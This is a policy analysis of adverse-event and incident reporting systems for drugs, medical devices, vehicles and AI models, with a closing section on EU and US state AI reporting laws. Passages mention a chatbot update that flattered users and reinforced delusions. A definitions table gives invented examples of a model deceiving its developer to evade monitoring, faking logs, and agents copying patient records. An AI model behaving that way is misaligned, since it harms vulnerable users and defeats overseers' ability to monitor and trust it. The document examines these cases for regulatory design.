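Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared reported reactions with those that occurred. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, or about one report for every 17 reactions. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, or one report for every 6 to 50 reactions. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%, so about one reaction in seven was reported. Because under-reporting varies this much, no fixed multiplier can turn a count of reports into a count of harms.

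Later evidence also points to underreporting. *FDA Fails to Protect Americans From Medical Device Industry*, from the Washington think tank CEPR, cites a 2012 government estimate that hospitals' internal incident systems captured only 14% of adverse events among the patients sampled. That estimate covers events missed inside hospitals, before anyone had considered reporting them to the FDA.

In *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, an episode of the podcast Drug Safety Matters, the Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann disputes the usual explanation that doctors underreport adverse drug reactions because they lack time. He argues that campaigns to raise reporting fail because they do not address what motivates doctors, which is caring for the patient in front of them. He proposes making it easy to document reactions in the patient's electronic record, where the note helps with treatment.

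Even a large number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is unless the number of devices in use is also known. In *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience Database*, researchers counted 1,016 device reports on MAGEC rods, which surgeons implant to straighten children's spines, but could not get the number of implants from the manufacturer. They estimated that 6,000 children had received the rods, which gives about one report for every six children. Most children have two rods, so the rate is about one report for every 12 rods. Both rates depend on an estimate that the manufacturer's sales records could have replaced.

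Reports also arrive late. Manufacturers filed 71% of about 4.4 million device reports from September 2019 to December 2022 within the 30-day limit and 9.1% after more than 180 days, according to a study in the medical journal *BMJ* described by the trade news site MedTech Dive. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that enforcement against a few companies could greatly reduce late reporting. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) calls for active surveillance based on routine health records.

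### The reports that the public could not see

From 1997 to 2019, the FDA let some device makers leave certain reports out of its public database, MAUDE. Under the Alternative Summary Reporting Program, a company with an exemption sent the agency a spreadsheet of injuries and malfunctions every quarter, half-year or year. Reports of deaths still went into MAUDE.

The reason was workload. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, told KFF Health News that about 15 staff had faced thousands of reports a month, many of them almost identical, and that spreadsheets would let them spot new problems or sudden rises faster. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, the outlet's 2019 investigation, brought the programme to public attention. By then the programme had covered about 100 types of device, and companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents through it since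 2016. Robert Califf, who had run the FDA until 2017, had never heard of it.

Doctors could not see most reports of malfunctions in surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler lock up during an operation, searched the public database, found nothing, and then surveyed leading surgeons. More than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

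Other exemptions hid injuries by letting companies group them in a single entry. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, could file one public "injury" report with an attached spreadsheet listing as many as 1,175 patients from lawsuits. The maker of the da Vinci surgical robot got a similar exemption soon after Marty Makary, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, had criticised its small number of public reports. As FDA commissioner, Makary launched AEMS in 2026.

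Disclosure led the FDA to end the programme in June 2019, revoke the exemptions and release 5.7 million of the hidden reports. The agency also reviewed stapler safety, and in 2021 it tightened its oversight of staplers and wrote to health care providers about using them safely. The manufacturer Medtronic reported 1,000 problems with surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after it lost its exemption. The increase is therefore weak evidence that staples had become more dangerous.

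Summary reporting continues. Since 2018 a separate voluntary programme has allowed quarterly summaries of certain malfunctions, which the FDA considers as effective as individual reports for monitoring safety. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, reports on a new *BMJ* study that found the agency had also continued to grant summary exemptions without publishing them. Of the summary reports, 57% described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. Another 11% listed one event when they covered several, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. The public files have a field for the number of events in a summary, but an analyst who relies on it will repeat any mistake the manufacturer made.

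### Reports about AI-enabled devices

Medical devices that contain AI already fall under these rules. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) counted 1,357 that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Lunde found that only 34 of them had links to registered prospective trials, and only three had studies of outcomes such as death or readmission. Adverse-event reports matter more because there is so little evidence from before the devices are sold.

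Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 adverse-event reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI-enabled devices, of which the FDA had cleared more than 800. Most of the reports concerned two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues conclude that the reporting system is not equipped to assess AI-enabled devices, rather than that nearly all the others are safe. The design of the reports supports their conclusion.

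The codes are one obstacle. For *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, researchers had to search MAUDE by manufacturer and device name, then sort the results by type of problem. Of the 27 main categories, one covers software, and it groups AI systems with ordinary programs. Recent totals from openFDA, the agency's public data service, suggest how much such labels can obscure. Between May and September 2026, 161,618 reports on devices of all kinds were marked as incorrect or imprecise results, and 9,388 as a computer software problem. An algorithm that missed a tumour could reasonably go under either label. Another 14,605 reports were marked as having no suitable code available.

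The report has no dedicated field for the software version either. The public device files include brand, model, catalogue number and lot, which suit physical devices such as pacemakers. An algorithm's version may appear in the written account or under "other ID number", if the reporter knew it.

A third obstacle is that each report covers a single event, while some AI failures become visible only across many patients. Suppose a program that reads brain scans misses 4% of bleeds when a hospital installs it. The hospital then buys a new scanner, whose images differ slightly from those used to train the program, and the miss rate rises to 8%. Radiologists miss bleeds too, so each case looks like an ordinary error rather than a malfunction. Babic and colleagues discuss this kind of change in the input data, known as covariate shift, as well as concept drift, in which the relation between the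 data and the disease changes. Detecting either one requires regularly comparing the program's output with confirmed diagnoses, and individual reports can't replace that comparison, however many there are.

### Proposals for chatbots and general AI

Several groups want a similar system for AI outside medicine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, recommends adverse-event reporting because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. They expect existing regulators could act on much of what such reporting uncovered without new powers.

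Gailmard and colleagues, who studied 11 existing reporting systems, offer the more detailed design. Under their proposal, developers must report a narrow set of severe events, while users and businesses that build on the models could report lesser harms voluntarily. Reports would go to the regulator that already covers the field, such as the FDA for medical device failures or the aviation authorities for cockpit failures. Legislators would authorize these agencies to update the definitions of reportable events, and the agencies would widen them if necessary as they gained capacity.

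The psychiatrist Allen Frances and a co-author surveyed chatbot harms in *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025). They call for testing before release and public reporting of "all adverse effects and complications", using drug regulation as their model. They collected their cases from academic databases and the press, and describe the result as anecdotal because there is no systematic monitoring.

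Whether to require reports of all events or only severe ones depends partly on volume. If OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning or intent held for a chatbot with 500 million weekly users, that would be 750,000 people a week. If the model responded badly to 8% of them, OpenAI's share for the end of 2025, there would be 60,000 events a week, or about 3 million a year. That is half of what the FDA handles for all its products, and it covers one kind of harm from one chatbot. The true figure is probably lower, since the 8% came from challenging conversations. Still, requiring a separate report for every case would recreate the workload that led the FDA to accept spreadsheets instead. Summaries are sensible for common events if the agency publishes them and checks the counts.

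### No prescriber

A patient gets a prescription drug through someone who knows what the drug is, when the patient started it and what the illness looked like beforehand. Chatbot users have no such person, and they may be the last to notice a harm such as a delusion.

The FDA already takes reports on products people buy for themselves, including cosmetics, dietary supplements and e-cigarettes, so a reporting system can work without prescribers, though it may catch far fewer events. *Adverse Event Reporting for Dietary Supplements*, a 2001 report by the inspector general of the US health department, estimated that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of adverse events from supplements. Manufacturers had no duty to report them at the time.

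A reporting duty on the company fills part of the gap. If ChatGPT had been a drug, the message that Jacob Irwin's mother sent to OpenAI in July 2025 would probably have triggered the 15-day reporting deadline, provided it mentioned his hospital stays. The message came from an identifiable person and concerned an identifiable patient and product. Relatives could report harm from AI products as doctors do for drugs, if companies gave them an obvious place to write and had to pass on what they received.

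Unlike a drug maker, an AI company also has a record of its product in use. Neither the California report's recommendation nor the division between mandatory and voluntary reports settles whether a company "knows" of an event when its software has flagged a conversation but nobody has read it. Counting only complaints would leave most harm unreported, while counting every flag would fill the system with false alarms. A workable rule might start the reporting period when an employee reviews the flag. It might also require the company to review a random sample and report the result, so that it could not reduce the number of reports by reviewing fewer flags.

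### A product that keeps changing

An approved drug has a fixed composition, and its maker needs the FDA's agreement to make important changes. For AI-enabled devices, the agency can approve a plan for future updates in advance. A general chatbot needs no approval for its first version or any later one, and users often cannot tell which version they used.

This makes the search for signals less reliable. Suppose that the 1,000 reports in the earlier example concern a chatbot, that the 30 cases are delusions, and that the comparison group is other software. If 25 of the 30 cases came from one update that accounted for only 100 of the reports, the ratio would be 25 for that update and about 0.6 for all the other versions together. If all the reports were pooled under one product name, the ratio would be 3, and an investigator would not know that a single update was responsible. This is easy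 to fix, because the company's logs show which version answered at any given time. If a report gives the account and the date, the company can add the version, and the law could require it to.

Comparing chatbots only with one another can hide a harm they all cause. If every chatbot flattered its users and delusions made up the same share of reports for each, the ratio of one chatbot's share to the share for the rest would be 1. Drug analysts face the same problem when a whole class of medicines causes the same reaction, and they widen the comparison to unrelated drugs. An AI agency would need reports on many other kinds of software to do the same, which is a reason not to limit the system to the largest chatbots.

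Deadlines would also need to be shorter. Drug makers have 15 days to file their most urgent reports. OpenAI began withdrawing its overly flattering April 2025 update in much less time than that, within days of its release. Reports filed on a 15-day deadline could still help establish what the update had done, but they would have come too late to prompt its withdrawal.

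## Vehicle defect and crash reporting

Carmakers in the United States, like drug makers, must report harms before anyone has proved the cause. They report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall. They must also report how many vehicles they build, so NHTSA can calculate complaint rates.

### Reporting before anyone admits a defect

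Congress created the current system in autumn 2000 with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, after the treads of Firestone tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers, peeled off at speed. NHTSA eventually received reports of 271 deaths. Ford had begun replacing the tyres in other countries before Firestone's US recall that August, and no law had required it to tell NHTSA.

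When NHTSA first asked for comments on how to apply the Act, it explained that manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, in the United States or abroad, that are "alleged or proven" to result from a possible defect. A manufacturer must therefore report a death that a bereaved family attributes to a possible defect, even if it rejects the family's claim.

NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* sets out what large manufacturers, including carmakers that build at least 5,000 light vehicles a year, must send each quarter. They report the number of warranty claims, consumer complaints, property damage claims and field reports (accounts of failures from dealers, company staff and others). They also send death and injury claims, copies of non-dealer field reports, and production figures. The counts for July to September 2026 were due on 2 December, about two months after the quarter ended.

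Companies already hold nearly all of this information, since their warranty departments count the repairs they pay for and their legal departments log the claims they must answer. NHTSA requires manufacturers to keep the underlying records for five years so that it can check the counts.

Once a manufacturer decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it must also notify NHTSA within five working days and recall the vehicles. Early warning reports are meant to expose a defect when the company has not made that decision or does not want to.

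### From a count to a recall

Auditors at the US Department of Transportation (DOT), NHTSA's parent department, traced how reports lead to recalls in the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts* (2015). At the time, NHTSA's defects office had 41 staff for the whole process:

1. Analysts run statistical tests on the quarterly counts, and a text filter on the field reports, to find models and components that stand out.
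2. They may ask the manufacturer for the documents behind a count.
3. A screener compares the pattern with consumer complaints, crash reports and service bulletins, and may propose an investigation.
4. Division chiefs or a panel accept or decline the proposal.
5. Investigators obtain the company's records and test the vehicles. If they find a defect, NHTSA asks for a recall, and it can order one if the company refuses.

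The early warning data had little influence on this process. Analysts had not worked out what their test scores would look like if no vehicle had a defect, so they could not tell a real trend from chance. They asked manufacturers for supporting documents an average of 23 times a year from 2006 to 2009, but four times a year from 2010 to 2014. Four of the eight advanced screeners said they were less likely to rely on the data because it arrived months late.

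The office relied mainly on consumer complaints. In 2014 it received nearly 78,000, and one employee screened them all, about 330 each working day. That employee spent half the day on other duties, which left roughly 45 seconds per complaint. The employee passed on about one in ten.

About 70% of the investigations opened in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls. The rate was high because officials were cautious and preferred cases likely to end in a recall, so they probably passed over real defects. In 2013 the office declined 32 of 56 proposals to investigate light vehicles and recorded no reason for 18 of those refusals.

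### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors (GM) cars could slip out of the "run" position when a driver's knee touched the key ring. The engine then cut out, and the power steering, power brakes and air bags stopped working. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million in the United States. The defect caused at least 124 deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations*.

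From 2003 to 2013, GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports on the affected cars and about 2,000 death and injury reports, roughly 90 of which mentioned a death. The auditors found that GM had filed descriptions of the same fault under different headings.

| Sent to NHTSA | What it described | GM's category |
|---|---|---|
| Field report, March 2005 | A GM employee's knee hit the key holder and a Cobalt stalled on a highway | Engine and engine cooling |
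| Service bulletin, February 2007 | The key turned by accident and the car lost its electrical systems | Steering |
| Field report, May 2007 | A GM employee's knee hit the key ring and a Pontiac Solstice's ignition turned off several times | Electrical |
| Death report, 2007 | A Cobalt hit trees with its ignition in "accessory", and the air bags did not open | None of the listed systems |

A statistical test can miss a defect when reports of it are split across several categories. Suppose a car model normally gets 50 reports a quarter under each of four codes, and a faulty switch adds 40. If all 40 go under one code, its count rises to 90. Random counts around 50 typically vary by about 7 (the square root of 50), so the rise is nearly six times the usual variation. If the 40 are spread evenly, each count rises to 60, which any one code would reach by chance in about one of every twelve quarters.

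The regulations offered 24 codes for vehicles with perhaps 15,000 components, and NHTSA's analysts declined to advise companies on which to use. A fault in an air bag part inside a seat could go under air bags, seats or electrical system. NHTSA's own contractors also made coding errors. When one driver reported that a knee had shut off the engine, they filed the account under headlight switches.

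The written accounts were more useful than the codes. In an analysis that came with the 2007 death report, a Wisconsin state trooper identified the ignition switch as the likely reason the air bags had failed. The trooper had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignitions turning off. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file that year, but neither noted the link.

A screener proposed an investigation in September 2007, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths in which the front air bags had not opened. The proposal did not mention the switch. The panel declined it, partly because air bag complaints were about as frequent as for similar cars. Panel members also believed that the bags had stayed shut because the drivers were not wearing seatbelts and the cars had left the road. The screener who was supposed to monitor the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over.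 From 2012 GM sent its field reports in a newer file format that the agency's text filter could not read. Before the recall, staff read one of the 13 later reports that may have concerned the switch.

The auditors did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything it knew. In a May 2014 consent order with NHTSA, GM admitted that it had missed the five-day deadline for reporting the defect and agreed to pay $35 million. NHTSA acknowledged that it had not challenged GM's incomplete answers, according to *Government investigators blast NHTSA in new safety report* (Morgan, 2015).

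The agency had also not checked what other manufacturers sent. It had never used its power to inspect their records, and the office's director told the auditors it relied on the "honor system". Staff said some companies wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid the word "fire". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company disclosed the omission in 2014. Four of the auditors' recommendations on early warning data were still open in autumn 2016, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General.

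### Crash reports for automated driving

Quarterly counts by component are less useful for cars whose software changes every few weeks than for a switch that fails in the same way for ten years. In June 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* introduced individual crash reports for automated vehicles. The order applies to named companies, currently 106. It covers automated driving systems, which drive without human supervision within set conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. NHTSA has amended it three times.

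| Issued | Main change |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | A web form replaced the PDF form; the reporting duties stayed the same |
| April 2023 | Less serious crashes moved to a new five-day report; NHTSA revised the definition of when a system counts as "engaged" |
| April 2025 | Five days replaced the one-day deadline for severe crashes; minor crashes need a report only in some cases; companies with no crashes no longer file monthly reports |

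*NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) summarises the 2023 changes, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives the current rules. A company has five calendar days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless cars, a crash that requires a tow truck also counts. The automated driving or driver-assistance system must have been running at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Companies report less serious driverless crashes monthly, generally when damage probably exceeds $1,000 or when the car hit something rather than being hit.

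The duty to report starts when a company receives "notice", which can come from a sensor, a customer, a lawsuit or a newspaper, whether or not the company has verified the facts. NHTSA rejected calls for independent verification because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh.

Under the 2025 amendment, companies no longer have to report tow-away crashes involving driver assistance unless the crash meets another criterion. Consumer Reports criticises this change in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* and argues that NHTSA should have strengthened the programme. NHTSA says the lighter rules help it concentrate on crashes that lead to investigations. It expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking a company about two hours.

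The order does not require companies to report mileage or near misses. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning system, not a means of comparing companies, and says the agency can ask for mileage during an investigation. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by GM, filed a crash report that was on time but misleading. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

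Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA under the one-day deadline then in force, but it omitted the dragging from both that report and a follow-up. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. In 2024 the state's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information. That September NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million and placed it under closer oversight. In November Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

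The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which GM had spent billions. Losing its permits stopped Cruise's driverless service in California, which probably gave other companies a stronger reason to report fully than the fines did. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision.

The missing detail was in the car's video and sensor data. A count of crashes would not have exposed the omission, because it already included the incident as a crash that injured a pedestrian. An AI company could likewise report a suicide accurately as a death and leave out what its chatbot had said beforehand. A regulator would need the right to see the underlying record, not only a summary.

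### What Waymo's mileage makes possible

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the mileage figure that the federal order omits. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles. The company announced in September that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes, or 82% fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

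Those two figures imply the others:

expected human crashes = 841 / 0.82 ≈ 1,026

Waymo crashes ≈ 1,026 − 841 = 185

Human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 0.7 for Waymo. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell, according to Enrico (2026) in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*.

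Outsiders would need to check the crashes, the miles and the human benchmark, and they can check the crashes fairly well. Waymo (2025) describes downloadable files that list crashes with their federal report numbers, so researchers can look them up in NHTSA's data. They can also judge fault from the crash descriptions. In 2025, the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious recent crashes and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a mechanical failure, a detached wheel, rather than a driving software error.

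Outsiders cannot count most of the miles themselves, although Waymo also reports mileage to California. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the number of crashes expected from human drivers would fall to 933, but the reduction would still be 80%.

The benchmark has more influence on the result. If the human crash rate were half of what Waymo assumes, the reduction would fall to 64%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers Waymo's driving up to 56.7 million miles, builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures, matched to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. Many human drivers never report minor collisions to the police, but Waymo must report them to NHTSA, so the comparison also depends on how researchers adjust for this difference.

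An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but the two studies cover different crashes and miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. Figures by city are worth publishing because only 8% of Waymo's miles are in Austin, so poor results there would barely change a national average.

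Small numbers are another reason for care. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or 55 fewer, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With only three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, accounting for chance alone.

A low crash rate also gives little information about dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo said the incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would have added nothing to the federal crash data or to Waymo's comparison.

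### From cars to chatbots

A regulator could require AI companies to send quarterly counts of complaints, legal claims and conversations for each version of a model, before anyone agreed on what had caused a harm. NHTSA's experience suggests that collecting reports is easier than interpreting them. A company needs about two hours to prepare a report, but understanding the ignition switch reports took time and training.

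Companies also have reason to word their reports carefully, because NHTSA can use them to demand a recall. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine other industries and found that few systems both teach safety lessons and hold companies to account. Fear of penalties can discourage people from volunteering information. NHTSA partly avoids this by making reports mandatory, but a company can still comply while concealing the defect, as "strange odor" shows.

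*From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, proposes giving regulators the power to recall companion chatbots, which are designed to simulate human relationships. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, but companies act partly because regulators could force them to. No US agency has that authority over companion chatbots. Bernstein would give it to the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body, and require companies to report harms and changes in use, such as the hours people spend with a chatbot. Bernstein responds to the objection that this would be a burden by saying that companies already collect such data for advertising and training.

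Carmakers can now fix some defects with a remote update, and a chatbot company could also disable a feature remotely for every user. OpenAI's withdrawal of an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users was in effect a voluntary recall. Remote fixes would not work for models that people have downloaded, because the developer cannot change or delete those copies.

Bernstein also argues that proposed bans on companion chatbots for minors are really recalls, since companies could redesign the products and bring them back. This comparison is weaker because a vehicle recall follows evidence about a particular model, whereas an age ban covers a whole category, including any safe products. Recalls can also hurt the users they are meant to protect. Bernstein notes that adults in relationships with chatbots have been very distressed when an update changed a companion's personality, and treats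 this as a reason to act before more people become attached.

### Naming the part that failed

A vehicle recall usually identifies a specific component, but a language model's harmful behaviour is harder to trace to one part. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted together during training, and engineers often cannot tell which of them make it flatter a user. A chatbot also includes standing instructions, a memory feature, filters and an app, any of which can contribute to a harm.

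Jacob Irwin's case could fit several headings. An investigator might blame the April 2025 model update, the saved notes about Irwin's mood, or the lack of intervention after hundreds of messages. If companies chose one heading for each report, as GM did, similar cases could be split among "model", "memory" and "filters", and each count might look normal.

AI incident reports could classify the harm separately from the suspected cause, as the FDA's device reports do. If they also listed the model version and the features in use, analysts could regroup the cases when they found a better explanation.

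A regulator would not always need to know the cause of a harm before acting. NHTSA's lawyers told the auditors that to force a recall, the agency must establish a defect's severity and either its frequency or its root cause. If one version of a chatbot led to 60 serious harms per million conversations and the previous version led to 20, with similar users and equally complete reporting, the regulator could require the company to restore the older version while engineers looked for the cause.

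## Laws that require AI companies to report incidents

Laws on advanced AI models require much less reporting than the rules for carmakers, which must report even claims they dispute and faults they have not diagnosed. In California and New York, AI developers must report mainly after a death, an injury or damage on a huge scale. EU rules cover more kinds of harm and more models. No general US law requires companies to report alarming behaviour they discover in testing.

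### Who reports, to whom and by when

The entries below for the EU Code of Practice and Illinois are based on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules for advanced AI by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| Rule | Who must report | Recipient | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Originally August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay |
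| EU Code of Practice | Signatories that develop the most capable general models | European AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The underlying duty began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
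| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | State authorities | 15 days | Approved in 2026 |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

### The European rules

Article 73 applies to AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores credit or assists the police. General chatbots usually fall outside that class. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused it. The reporting deadline runs from the day the provider became aware of the incident, and the provider may file an incomplete report first.

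The provider must then investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The authority has seven days to take measures, such as a recall. Makers of AI-enabled medical devices already report injuries under device law, so the only additional incidents Article 73 requires them to report are breaches of fundamental rights.

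Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems to no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Only providers of high-risk systems must file these reports, so delaying those rules would in practice delay the reports too.

Developers of general models have a separate duty. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 arithmetic operations of training, its developer must report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, turns that phrase into fixed periods for the first report:

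- an event that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure: two days;
- a serious breach of cybersecurity: five days;
- a death: ten days;
- serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment: fifteen days.

While an incident remains unresolved, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report, with an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Developers that declined to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, must still report incidents under the Act, but the Code's deadlines do not apply to them. Under the Act, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and, if necessary, require the developer to withdraw it.

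### California and New York

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Legislature copied this threshold in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Covered companies must report incidents whatever their size, but only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be fined for not reporting.

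The 10^26 threshold covers few models. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would therefore cover about six times as many. These are outside estimates, and an agency may have no better way to check which developers the law applies to. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and to favour definitions that outsiders can verify.

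California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that put off classifying an event could argue that it had not yet discovered an incident. New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) leaves less room for delay because its 72-hour period begins either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has.

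The 24-hour duty is also narrow, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and most kinds of critical safety incident require someone to have been hurt. The company must warn the police or another suitable authority, which need not be the office that collects the reports.

Both states require a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the offices are required to review only those from developers.

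California's office can then pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies. New York's office can pass it to any government body and must consider sending it to the attorney general. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the confidential reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to start because its reporting office is part of its financial regulator.

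Neither law's reporting section gives the office power to question the developer, inspect its records or order a repair, so on its own the office would not meet Foege's standard that collecting data should lead to action.

New York has more room to adapt than California. Its office may add reporting requirements by regulation, including information about what happened after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). It can also charge large developers for its running costs. California's SB 53 has no such charge, and it authorises incident-reporting regulations only on which federal rules can stand in for the state's own. A developer following one of those federal rules could satisfy California's requirement and might send the state nothing. New York also allows federal rules to stand in for its own, but it requires developers to send it a copy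 of every federal report.

Large developers in both states must also submit a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are due even if no incident has occurred, so they are the only regular reports that can reach a state before any harm.

Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that New York opened its portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers have until 1 January to register.

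### What the state definition leaves out

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same four parts. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Part | What must have happened | What would not count |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone accessed, altered or copied the weights (the numbers that make up the model) without permission, and a person died or suffered injury as a result | Thieves copy the weights, and nobody has been hurt yet |
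| Catastrophic harm | A model materially contributed to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | A fraud run by a model takes $900 million |
| Loss of control | A developer lost control of a model, and this caused death or injury | Agents copy a hospital's patient records and hurt nobody |
| Deception | A model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | A model fakes its logs in a test of whether it will fake logs |

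The part on catastrophic harm also requires that the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. It excludes harm from lawful federal activity and from information that was publicly available elsewhere.

Almost none of the harms discussed so far would qualify. Jacob Irwin spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals after conversations in which ChatGPT was working as an everyday product. Stein-Erik Soelberg's case involved two deaths, but the developer would have to report it only if a chatbot agreeing with a deluded user counts as a "loss of control", which the laws do not define. Conversations in which a chatbot handles suicidal thoughts badly fall outside the definition, however many there are. The EU's list includes serious harm to a person's health,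 so a hospital stay like Irwin's could qualify there if the developer accepted that its model had led to it.

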